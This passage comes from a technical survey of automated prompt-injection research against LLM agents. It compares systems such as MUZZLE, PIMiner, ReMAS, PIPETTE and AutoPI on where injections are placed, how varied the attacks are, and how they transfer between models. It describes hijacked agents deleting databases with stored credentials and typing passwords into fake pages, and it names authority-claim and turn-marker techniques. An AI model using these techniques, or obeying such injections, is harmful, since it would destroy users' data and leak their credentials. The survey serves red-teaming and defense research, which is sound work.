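| Classifieds (marketplace) | Delete the user's account | 3 | 1 |
| Classifieds | Remove a competing listing | 4 | 3 |
| Classifieds | Change the account's e-mail address | 4 | 1 |
| Classifieds | Delete a table in a separate database | 5 | 2 |
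| Gitea | Delete the user's Postmill account | 4 | 1 |

The paper reports 44 distinct attacks, which is the number of searches that succeeded out of 100, including tests with two other models and a second web agent. Many pursued the same goal on the same site, so they aren't 44 different kinds of attack.

Three of the 44 crossed from one application to another, in the two scenarios at the bottom of the table. In one, the user asked the agent to browse a marketplace, and the agent opened a database application, logged in with stored credentials and deleted the orders table. The most successful attack in the table sent the agent to a fake verification page, where it entered the user's name and password. GPT-4o tended not to reveal them when an injection contained a direct request for them.

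Comments and replies were the most effective places on all three sites. Anyone with an account can add one to a page the agent already reads. New forum posts usually disappeared down the feed before the agent saw them.

Learning from failed runs mainly turned partial hijackings into complete ones. After the first attempt, the target had adopted the injected goal in 40 of the 55 searches in the table and completed it in nine. By the end, it had adopted the goal in 43 and completed it in 18. Some of this gain may come from trying again, since the agent behaves differently from run to run. Syros and colleagues didn't test repeating an attack without revising it.

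When rerun on three selected goals, MUZZLE's injections succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, compared with 6 of 30 for a fixed template from WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents. The comparison favors MUZZLE because the researchers selected goals for which they already had a successful attack. The target agents were also fairly weak by current standards, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B with no dedicated defense against injection.

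### Does ranking the places help?

To test the Grafter, Syros and colleagues ran searches for the collaborator goal without revision. Two of five succeeded when the Grafter chose the place, but none did with a random page element or with the issue title. These baselines are easy to beat because the random choices included buttons and links, where an attacker can't plant text, and every injection was too long for the title field. A better baseline would be a random choice among the text fields that the agent had read.

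Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with a simple frequency-based ranking at choosing where to place a fixed injection. With one attempt on the AgentDojo-based tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 and the ranking scored 0.53. GPT-5.4 did better at some query budgets on office workflows, and the two were about equal on coding. A language model's judgment of where to attack may therefore add little to a record of what has worked before.

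Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. In the first stage it learned to write injections, while a fixed ranking of places, based on success rates in the training data, determined where they went. In the second stage it also learned to choose the place. They tested the attackers in eight settings, combining two test sets (of 24 and 30 cases) with four versions of the reward. The fully trained attacker beat the first-stage attacker choosing its own places in all eight settings, by 5 to 48 percentage points. But when the first-stage attacker used the fixed ranking, it did better than the fully trained one in five settings, worse in two and equally well in one.

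Putting an injection in a good place also doesn't make up for weak wording. Against GPT-5.4, the trained attacker succeeded in a third of cases, while three hand-written templates failed every time, even in the places the attacker had chosen.

### PIMiner's agents and memory

PIMiner, the system by Wang and colleagues that keeps a library of strategy files, also divides the work among several language-model agents, but it doesn't choose where to attack because the benchmark specifies where the injection goes. A router picks up to three strategy files for each case, an attacker writes and revises the injections, and a digester updates the files after a round of training. Each agent runs as a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a Python program passes information between them.

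The attacker draws on three kinds of memory:

- **The current case.** It sees its earlier injections, the target's responses and its own analysis of each failure.
- **The current benchmark and target.** It receives short summaries of the cases it has already attacked.
- **The strategy library.** This carries over to new benchmarks and targets. The digester groups successful attacks by how they work rather than how they are worded, and uses failures to narrow the conditions under which it recommends a strategy.

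Wang and colleagues started PIMiner with an empty library and trained it on 20 cases from AgentDojo and 20 from IPIArena, a set of 41 cases from a public competition. They attacked each training case up to ten times on each of four models, for at most 1,600 attempts. PIMiner then succeeded within ten attempts on 76.2% of the 21 remaining IPIArena cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded on only one case.

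With a single attempt, PIMiner succeeded on 28.6% of the cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while human competitors averaged 1.0%. The gap doesn't measure skill alone, because PIMiner had already practiced on that model with other cases from the same competition.

PIMiner had mixed results against PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning. Within ten attempts on AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded more often on GPT-5-nano (53% to 38%), less often on GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%) and about as often on GPT-4o-mini (73% to 78%). PISmith's figures come from its own paper and not from the 30 test cases used for PIMiner. With only 30 cases, each PIMiner figure is uncertain by roughly 16 to 18 points.

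PIMiner also scored far higher on InjecAgent than the published results for TAP and PAIR, but its attacker was Claude Opus 4.7, a very strong model. The ablation is better evidence that memory helps. On four targets that the system hadn't trained on, the library and the summaries together raised average success by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each baseline was the same attacker with only its memory of the current case.

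Training PIMiner cost about $147, with $115 spent on the attacker, $12 on the router and digester, and $20 on the targets. Wang and colleagues emphasize the $20 because a Claude Code subscription can cover the rest. They compare it with the over $100 that target queries cost in reinforcement learning against a model like GPT-5. The total costs are similar, but PIMiner's library covers several targets, while PISmith trains a new attacker for each.

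### When one agent passes text to another

In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads the attacker's text may not be the one that can carry out the injected goal. The text then has to reach the right agent in a form that still works. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a coordinator that reads the user's message, picks a specialized sub-agent and may rewrite the message before forwarding it. This is direct prompt injection because the attacker is the user, who wants the sub-agent's hidden system message. An indirect injection can also be rewritten or sent to the wrong agent on the way to its target.

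Their method, ReMAS, trains two attacker models. One writes a prompt $p$ that works on the sub-agent, and the other writes a wrapper that gets it past the coordinator. If $x$ is the text that the sub-agent receives, the second model's reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\text{edits}(x, p)}{\max(|x|, |p|)}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\exp\left(-3\,\frac{\big||x|-|p|\big|}{|p|}\right)$$

when the coordinator picks the right sub-agent, and zero otherwise. The first term measures how much of the wording survives, counting the words that one would have to add, delete or replace. The second penalizes a change in length.

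Averaged over seven kinds of sub-agent, PAIR reached the right one in 24% of attempts and obtained its system message in 6%. ReMAS reached it in 99% and obtained the message in 81%. If every success required reaching the right sub-agent, PAIR succeeded in about 26% of the attempts that reached it and ReMAS in about 81%. Better routing therefore accounts for roughly a fourfold gain, and a more effective prompt for another threefold. The system ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

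There is less evidence on indirect injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that in a six-agent test system, injections in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the coordinator succeeded 28% of the time.

MUZZLE's second target, Agent-E, also consists of two agents. A planner sends each step to a browser agent and receives only whether the step succeeded, so it can't detect when an injection has taken over the browser agent. This could explain why Agent-E completed the injected goal in 7 of 15 searches on Gitea, compared with 3 of 15 for BrowserUse, but 15 searches per agent are too few to confirm it.

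### What a real outsider could reproduce

These systems give the attacker different powers:

| System | Choice of place | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUZZLE | Any suitable element the agent encountered | All traffic between a local copy of the agent and its model | Whatever an ordinary user can post, and the attacker's own websites |
| Guo and colleagues' attacker | From a prepared list | The user's task, the list of places and, in training, a reward for each attack | One place on the list |
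| PIMiner | Fixed by the benchmark | Each step of the agent in training, then its final output and whether the attack worked | The benchmark's slot |
| ReMAS | Fixed: the user's message | The chosen sub-agent and forwarded text in training, then only the final response | The user's message |

GPT-Red usually doesn't choose where to attack either. Of the findings above, MUZZLE's attacks through comments and replies are probably the easiest to reproduce. An outsider can open an account on the site, run an open-source agent at home and pay for access to the same model. Syros and colleagues argue that the method also works on proprietary agents, because these agents send their requests to the model over a network. This seems doubtful for agents that run entirely on the provider's servers, where an outsider can't intercept the traffic.

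Attacks that cross applications require more knowledge. The attacker has to know that the agent holds credentials for a second service, and an outsider is unlikely to know the address of a company's internal database. MUZZLE also assumes the attacker knows the user's task. It writes the final injection directly into the sandbox's data, whereas a real attacker would have to submit it through the site.

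Some places an agent reads are hard for outsiders to edit. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, distinguishes the places an agent reads from the places where an attacker can plant text. Only places that are both are open to attack. A README file may be an effective place for an injection, but a stranger can't normally change one in somebody else's project. The attacker would need the owner to accept the change, or the victim to download a project that the attacker controls.

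### The cost of live environments

Researchers test attacks in sandboxes because a successful attack on a working website can delete an account or publish a scam link, and a deleted account must be restored before the next attempt. MUZZLE runs in The Zoo, a set of simulated websites that can communicate with each other and that a program can restore to an exact earlier state. Earlier sandboxes such as WebArena kept their applications separate, which made them unsuitable for studying attacks that cross between sites.

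One successful search on Postmill took about 15 minutes. Starting and resetting the environment took 36% of that time, running the web agents took 35%, and writing and testing injections on the saved request took only 14%.

Running the agents and resetting the sites took 10.5 minutes. MUZZLE runs the target at least four times in a successful search, so each run with its reset took at most about 2.6 minutes. At that rate, on one copy of the sandbox, AutoInject's 260 runs for one case would take 11 hours, and RL-Hammer's 99,000 training runs would take about 180 days. Using parallel copies would shorten the wait but require the same amount of computation.

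AdvAgent avoided this by training and testing on saved copies of web pages. Such a test can show that an agent takes a wrong first step, but not whether it would then log in to a second site and delete the data there.

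## Getting varied attacks instead of one repeated trick

Choosing a better place for an injection makes more attacks succeed, but the successes may all come from the same trick. Mode collapse is the narrowing of an attacker model's output to a few near-identical attacks, and training an attacker only for success encourages it. Suppose an attacker uses technique $k$ for a share $q_k$ of its injections, and the technique works with probability $s_k$. The average reward is

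$$\bar r = \sum_k q_k s_k$$

An attacker's overall success rate is the average of its techniques' success rates, weighted by how often it uses each one. That average is highest when the attacker always uses its best technique, even if that technique works 61% of the time and the next best works 60%. Often the attacker doesn't find the best technique, because training reinforces whatever happened to work first. PISmith's entropy bonus only partly fixes this, because it acts on tokens, and an attacker can vary its words while repeating one technique.

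Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer converged on a single pattern in each training run, though the pattern varied with the random seed. One learned attack was a fixed opening and closing around the injected goal, so a tester could have reused that template without the attacker model.

### What a narrow attacker costs

A tester who relies on an attacker that repeats one trick learns of one weakness and may overestimate how well the target resists other attacks. *AutoPI* cites an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to imitate the markers of a conversation turn. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so its search missed attacks that would have worked.

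Training the target on a narrow set of attacks may also protect it less than the attacker's success rate suggests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 cases from AgentDyn and trained targets on every injection that worked. They then tested the targets on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in the training: a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, TAP, and an evolutionary search. Their measure, worst-case ASR, is the highest of the three success rates.

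Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 69% of the training cases and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer did so in 33% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the target trained on PISmith's injections had a worst-case ASR of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The difference was eight cases out of 40. It was only one or two cases in three further comparisons that used another target or training method, and PISmith's injections gave the better result in one of them. A more successful attacker therefore doesn't always produce a better training set, but the experiment doesn't establish that mode collapse is the reason.

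### Four rewards for variety

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for writing texts that differ from each other. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards with RL-Hammer, each based on a different measure of similarity. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. BERTScore matches individual words by their meaning in context. Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of whole texts, and in the fourth measure GPT-4o-mini judges how alike the texts are. In this table, lower scores mean more variety:

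| Reward added to success | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to the judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved the measure it was based on, with almost no loss in ASR. But when the researchers read the injections, they found variations of the same attack. With the BLEU reward, the attacker changed capitalization and swapped words. With the embedding reward, it put an irrelevant question in front of nearly the same text each time. The language model judge rated those injections as almost completely different, so its ratings didn't reveal the repetition either.

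Another flaw in the measures is that they count differences between the injected goals as variety. An attacker that only states the injected goal, with no technique, would get 0.01 for BLEU, 0.27 for embedding similarity and 0.00 from the judge. These bare requests look varied because one is about a door lock and another about a bank password. Much of the measured variety can therefore come from the list of goals the tester supplied.

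### How the measures disagree

An invented set of four injections shows why the choice of measure matters. All four ask the calendar assistant to e-mail the same greeting:

- **A** claims that an administrator has approved the e-mail.
- **B** makes the same claim in entirely different words.
- **C** is A's text with a short, unrelated question in front.
- **D** keeps most of A's words but arranges them as a status message from the calendar software.

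Suppose we group the injections by each measure, and two injections share a group in the last column if training the target to resist one also makes it resist the other.

| Injection | Surface wording | Meaning | Technique | Weakness in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 |

Grouping the four injections by surface wording, meaning or technique produces two groups each time, and three of the six possible pairs count as different. The scores are therefore identical, but each measure separates a different injection from the other three. A tester who can keep only two attacks, starting with A, would add B for varied wording, C for varied meaning or D for varied technique.

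In this example, the target's one weakness is that it trusts any text that mentions an administrator's approval. Another target might learn to resist A but still fall for D because it trusts anything that looks like software output. That target would have two weaknesses, even though the attack texts are the same. Counting weaknesses is closest to what a developer needs to know, but it requires retraining the target or running each attack on several targets. Counting techniques takes less compute and is at least unaffected by the tricks that exploited RL-Hammer's rewards.

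### Training against many targets

Wallace and colleagues saw mode collapse in self-play with a single target. They reduced it by adding more targets, especially ones highly resistant to different kinds of attack. With several targets, $s_k$ in the formula for the average reward depends on the target, so the best technique against one model may be useless against another. GPT-Red can use its query tool to test which technique works against a given target.

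Adding targets probably wouldn't make the attacks more varied if each attack had to work on all of them. RL-Hammer encourages a single universal trick because its reward is highest when an injection hijacks both targets, whereas GPT-Red has to hijack only the target it faces.

To check whether GPT-Red was adapting to its targets, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine models with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which the researchers interpret as evidence that GPT-Red had found different strategies for different models.

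This is indirect evidence of variety, because two injections can use the same technique and differ in a detail that matters to only one of the targets. An attacker could also pass the test by repeating one trick per target. That would make nine tricks in all, but each developer would still see mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attempts vary a lot even within a single training environment, but they base this on reading examples.

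### PIPETTE's reward for unfamiliar strategies

PIPETTE also trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, but it rewards a successful injection for working in a way that earlier ones don't explain. It compares explanations of how the injections work instead of the injections themselves, whose names, addresses and account numbers can dominate a comparison. The reward takes four steps:

1. **Explain.** A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An injection that combines strategies gets several explanations.
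2. **Build a dictionary.** An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The program then looks for 32 basic strategies, also vectors, from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations.
3. **Compare.** For a new injection, the program finds the basic strategies that best rebuild its explanation. Another language model grades how fully the top five account for the way the injection works.
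4. **Reward.** The less the dictionary explains a successful injection, the more the attacker earns.

The second step is called dictionary learning. Let the columns of $\mathbf{X}$ be the explanations, the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ the basic strategies, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ the amounts of each strategy in each explanation. The program solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{D},\,\mathbf{\Gamma}}\ \tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{D}\mathbf{\Gamma}\|_F^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{\Gamma}\|_{1,1}$$

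with each column of $\mathbf{D}$ limited to a length of at most 1. The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalizes large amounts in $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ and sets many of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. One strategy the program learned was to pretend that the user's task is complete and then give new instructions. Another was to present the injected goal as an item on the agent's own task list.

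Let $E$ be the grade from the third step, rescaled so that 1 means fully explained and 0 means not explained at all. The coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = H\,(1-E)$$

where $H$ is 1 if the injection hijacked the target and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $H$ stops the attacker from earning a reward for strange text that doesn't work.

He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps because, with a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. Each time, the program keeps the old explanations and adds those of new attacks with $E$ below 0.5. If the dictionary covered only the latest attacks, the attacker could return to an old strategy once it was no longer in the dictionary.

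PIPETTE normalizes each reward separately within a group of six injections, then adds the results, with a weight of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. Suppose two injections in a group succeed. One uses a familiar strategy ($E=1$) and the other a mostly new one ($E=0.25$). Leaving out a small reward for correct format, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{familiar}}\approx 1.19,\qquad A_{\text{new}}\approx 2.53,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}\approx -0.93$$

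The attacker still learns from the familiar success, but the new one counts about twice as much. However, normalizing enlarges small differences in the grades, as it does with AutoInject's judge. If the grader had rated the second injection as mostly familiar, with $E=0.75$, its advantage would have been exactly the same.

### Did the hardened targets resist new attacks?

He and colleagues trained targets on PIPETTE's injections in the same way as on the other two attackers' and repeated the test on 40 cases. In the imitation method, the target learns to act on an injected input as it had acted on the clean one. The table shows worst-case ASR, so lower is better for the developer:

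| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Targets trained on PIPETTE's injections did best in every row, though only by three to six cases over the next best. PIPETTE also collected the most injections (8,299 against Qwen3-4B), but size alone is unlikely to explain the lead, since PISmith's sets were larger than RL-Hammer's and gave no such advantage. PISmith is the closest thing to a control for the coverage reward because both methods use the same kind of entropy term, but they also sample their injections differently.

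PIPETTE also has its own method for training the target on these injections. The target learns to check, before each tool call, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the call serves the user's request. The training also rewards individual tokens that would be more probable if the target had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it.

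With both halves in place, the evolutionary search's success rate fell from 70% to 5% against Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% against GPT-OSS-20B. When not under attack, both models completed about as many tasks as before. These gains come from both better attacks and a better training method, so the table is the fairer test of variety. The search used an attacker model with only four billion parameters and made at most 248 attempts per case. PIPETTE also runs its attacker only against the original target, so unlike self-play, it can't find weaknesses that appear only after hardening.

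### AutoPI's sweep through a taxonomy

AutoPI takes the choice of technique away from the attacker model. It works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy that classifies injections by how someone has built the text rather than by their goal or location. The six classes are overriding instructions, imitating a trusted source, obfuscation, social engineering, framing the request as a fictional or special situation, and dictating the form of the answer. They divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The search on each case has up to three stages:

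1. **Seed.** AutoPI tries a fixed template. On AgentDojo this is the "important message".
2. **Explore.** The attacker model writes one injection for each sub-technique, based on its definition and an example.
3. **Exploit.** A judge model reads each failed run and diagnoses the failure. The attacker model then writes three variants with the same sub-technique.

This adds up to at most $1+132\times(1+3)=529$ attempts, though the search normally stops at the first success. A tester can skip stages, for instance by using every attempt on rewrites of the seed.

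To measure coverage, the researchers took the first successful injection on each case and had Claude Opus 5.5 label its techniques three times, without telling it which attacker wrote the injection. A technique counted if two of the three labelings included it. The table shows results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. In the table, ASR is the share of cases with at least one success when no attacker uses more compute than AutoPI's full search. Coverage comes from longer runs of the two trained attackers.

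| Attacker | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, all stages | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, seed and exploration | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed only | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

The attacker that hijacked the most cases was among the least varied. More than 99% of the successful injections from Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority. In AutoPI, rewriting the seed also succeeded in far more cases than the full search but used fewer techniques. *AutoPI* cites a similar result from ASPIRE, a system that counts vulnerabilities as distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. A search that only refined known attacks had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% compared with 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct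 vulnerabilities instead of 81.

AutoPI's lead in coverage depends on the measure. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's full search averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. In a comparison of embeddings of the same attacks, PIMiner's were as varied as AutoPI's with one embedding model and more varied with another. On IPIArena, with only eight successes each, PIMiner used 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, largely because a PIMiner injection combines about five techniques and an AutoPI injection fewer than two. Counting all five may give PIMiner too much credit, since one of them might be enough to hijack the target.

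AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 cases against Claude Haiku 5.5, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each succeeded in five. The template alone had succeeded in four, so the successes were too few to say much about variety. The researchers did not train a target on AutoPI's attacks, so it is still untested whether 31 techniques make a better training set than 22.

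## Transfer to other models and tasks

The searches described so far run their target hundreds or thousands of times. An outsider can rarely run an agent that often, but may be able to search for attacks on a similar one. A developer with a new model would save a lot of work if attacks found on the old model still worked. The outsider and the developer both rely on transfer, which occurs when an attack succeeds on a model or task that the search did not use.

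An attack can transfer as a fixed text, a wrapper or a trained attacker. A fixed text contains its injected goal, so it can be reused only for that goal. A wrapper stays the same while the goal inside it changes. A trained attacker carries over its weights, which it uses to write a new text for each case. In practice, a trained attacker can end up writing the same wrapper around every goal, as happened in one of RL-Hammer's training runs.

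Studies also differ in which attacks they try on the new model. Let $P(s)$ be the share of injections that work on the source model, where the search took place, and $P(t)$ the share of the same injections that work on another target. Then

$$P(t) = P(s)\,P(t \mid s) + \big(1-P(s)\big)\,P(t \mid \text{not } s)$$

Some experiments try every injection on the target and report the success rate, $P(t)$. Others try only the injections that worked on the source and report $P(t \mid s)$, which is usually higher. An attacker can discard injections that fail on the source before sending any, so $P(t \mid s)$ is the probability that an injection they would send works on the target. $P(t)$ is a better guide to how many cases the method covers.

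### New tasks for the same model

Hofer and colleagues built their universal injections on 18 training pairs, which combined three user tasks with two injected goals in each of Workspace, Banking and Slack. In some of the 80 test pairs, both the user task and the goal had appeared in training, while in others only one or neither had. The 20 Travel pairs came from a domain not used in training.

TAP's wrappers succeeded in about 21% of attempts in Travel, averaged over the two target models. They never succeeded there against GPT-5, but against Qwen3-4B they did almost as well as on familiar tasks, succeeding about 42% of the time if the average gives both models equal weight. Hofer and colleagues attribute this transfer to the coercive wording that works on the small model, since a claim of administrator authority doesn't depend on whether the agent is booking a flight or paying a bill. GCG's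 wrappers lost more of their success on unfamiliar tasks than TAP's did.

The failure on GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Within the three training domains, the wrappers worked at least as well on new combinations of task and goal as on familiar ones, so Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search had overfitted to the domains and not to individual tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the wrappers succeeded at least once on about 24 of the 60 pairs outside Travel (40%) but on none of the 20 Travel pairs, where the same rate would predict about eight. But the goals in Travel may be harder to achieve. Including some Travel pairs in a wrapper's training set would help to distinguish the two explanations.

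The choice of training cases matters a great deal for a trained attacker. Yin and colleagues tested an attacker on 13 datasets without tools. It had been trained on 100 examples from one of them, a question-answering dataset on which it succeeded in 94% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Its success rate was still 86% or higher on ten of the other 12 datasets, but fell to 61% on one where the user tells the model to give only the answer. RL-Hammer, trained on the same examples, dropped from 78% on the training dataset to 1% on the answer-only dataset.

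Adding 100 training examples from each of two more datasets raised PISmith's average from 87% to 99%. Both datasets were also in the test, but even perfect scores on them would have raised the average by less than four points. Most of the gain therefore came from datasets the attacker had never trained on.

The effect was larger on agents. Retraining PISmith with software-repository tasks from AgentDyn added to the original Workspace tasks raised its ASR against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo from 24% to 52%. The added tasks included none from AgentDojo, so the gain carried over from one benchmark to another. In both experiments, however, the attacker's training data grew in both quantity and variety, and the results don't separate their effects.

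### Token strings on other models

Hofer and colleagues also took GCG injections that they had found on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 pairs of user task and goal, selecting injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once:

| Target | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
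| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The strings kept an ASR of 22% to 36% within the Qwen family and almost none outside it, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a partial exception. The universal injections transferred better. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three-quarters of their source-model ASR, while the single-task injections kept about 40%. A text that has to work on 18 training pairs can't depend much on the details of one transcript, and it may depend less on the details of one model for the same reason.

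These figures are estimates of $P(t \mid s)$. Over all 80 pairs, the single-task injections had an ASR of only 23.0% on Qwen3-4B. If the injections that failed there would also fail on Qwen3-32B, the ASR on the larger model over all 80 pairs would be roughly

$$24.7\% \times \frac{23.0}{61.3} \approx 9\%$$

Some of that success may come from the readable request rather than the optimized tokens around it. The request works without those tokens in about 11% of cases against Qwen3-4B and could also work on the larger Qwen models.

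Wen and colleagues got equally poor transfer on InjecAgent. Their strongest GCG strings succeeded in 3% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 1% against GPT-4o, compared with 2% and 0% for the bare request. Hofer and colleagues point out that they optimized on a single source model. GCG's inventors had improved transfer by optimizing one string on several models at once, which might also help against agents.

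### RL-Hammer's attackers on each other's targets

Wen and colleagues tested each of their trained attackers on all of their target models, using the same 100 test cases and counting every injection. Each row in this table shows one attacker's ASRs, with the models it trained on in bold. All the attackers also trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the easy target.

| Trained on | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
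|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy target only | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 99% | 41% | 11% | 4% | 11% | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 94% | **98%** | 56% | 38% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 59% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 7% | **92%** | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63% | 80% | 63% | 18% | 17% | 6% | **29%** | **72%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 97% | 63% | **92%** | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
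| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 46% | 2% | 8% | 36% | **83%** | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45% | 89% | 26% | 24% | **77%** | 8% | 2% | 0% |

Transfer depends heavily on the target model. None of these attackers had trained on GPT-4o-mini, but those that had trained on a second model hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 41% to 97% of cases. The attacker that had trained on GPT-5 succeeded against it in 72% of cases, but no other attacker exceeded 1%. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with attackers trained on other models would have wrongly concluded that it was almost immune.

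Transfer between two models also depends on the direction. The attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded in 63% of cases against GPT-4o, but the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded in only 1% against GPT-5. The attacker trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 36% against Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 8% in the other direction. Attacks didn't always transfer within a model family. The GPT-5-mini attacker failed completely against GPT-5, although it did well against GPT-4o-mini.

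Individual cells are weak evidence because the trick that RL-Hammer converges on varies with the random seed. If each row comes from one run, a cell shows how well one trick worked on one model, and a second run might have found a trick that transfers differently. The broad differences between columns are more reliable because they appear across several attackers.

### AutoInject's two transfer tests

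Chen and colleagues tested how well AutoInject's learned suffixes work when both the task and the model are new. They trained the suffixes on five banking cases on which the attack had done well, with GPT-5-nano as the target, then reused each suffix unchanged. For comparison, they trained an RL-Hammer attacker on 114 banking cases with the same target. Unlike the fixed suffixes, this attacker could write a new text for each test case.

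In one test, both methods pursued a single injected goal across all 16 banking user tasks. The other used eight pairs of task and goal, two from each of AgentDojo's four domains. The average ASRs were:

| Target | One banking goal: AutoInject | One banking goal: RL-Hammer | Eight mixed pairs: AutoInject | Eight mixed pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
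| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | – | – | 10.0% | 25.0% |

One would expect the mixed pairs to be harder, since most of them come from domains the suffixes had never seen. AutoInject did better on them against every model that appears in both tests, and against Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference is 54 percentage points. The probable reason is the choice of goals. A test with one goal stands or falls with how readily the target carries out that goal. Two of the eight mixed pairs also use it, and if the suffixes did no better on those two than in the other test, their ASR on the remaining six was

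$$\frac{8 \times 0.558 - 2 \times 0.017}{6} \approx 0.74$$

Neither 1.7% nor 55.8% is therefore a good estimate of how well the suffixes transfer to Gemini 2.5 Flash in general.

The results also depend on the fixed template in front of the suffixes. Running the template alone on the same eight pairs would show how much the learned suffixes contributed.

The most frequent suffixes across the experiments were nearly nonsensical and built around a repeated liturgical word. The best of them worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 against GPT-4o-mini and 46 against GPT-4.1-nano, but only 5 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 against GPT-5-nano. If Chen and colleagues tried it on all 949 cases, its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.4%, compared with 0.5% for the bare request and 23.6% for the "important message" template without a suffix.

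The attacks' success on the mixed pairs came with a drop in completed user tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 50% of the user tasks without an attack and 6.7% with AutoInject's suffixes. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 75% to 37.5%. A user would be much more likely to notice these attacks than ones optimized for the specific case, which usually let the agent complete the user's task.

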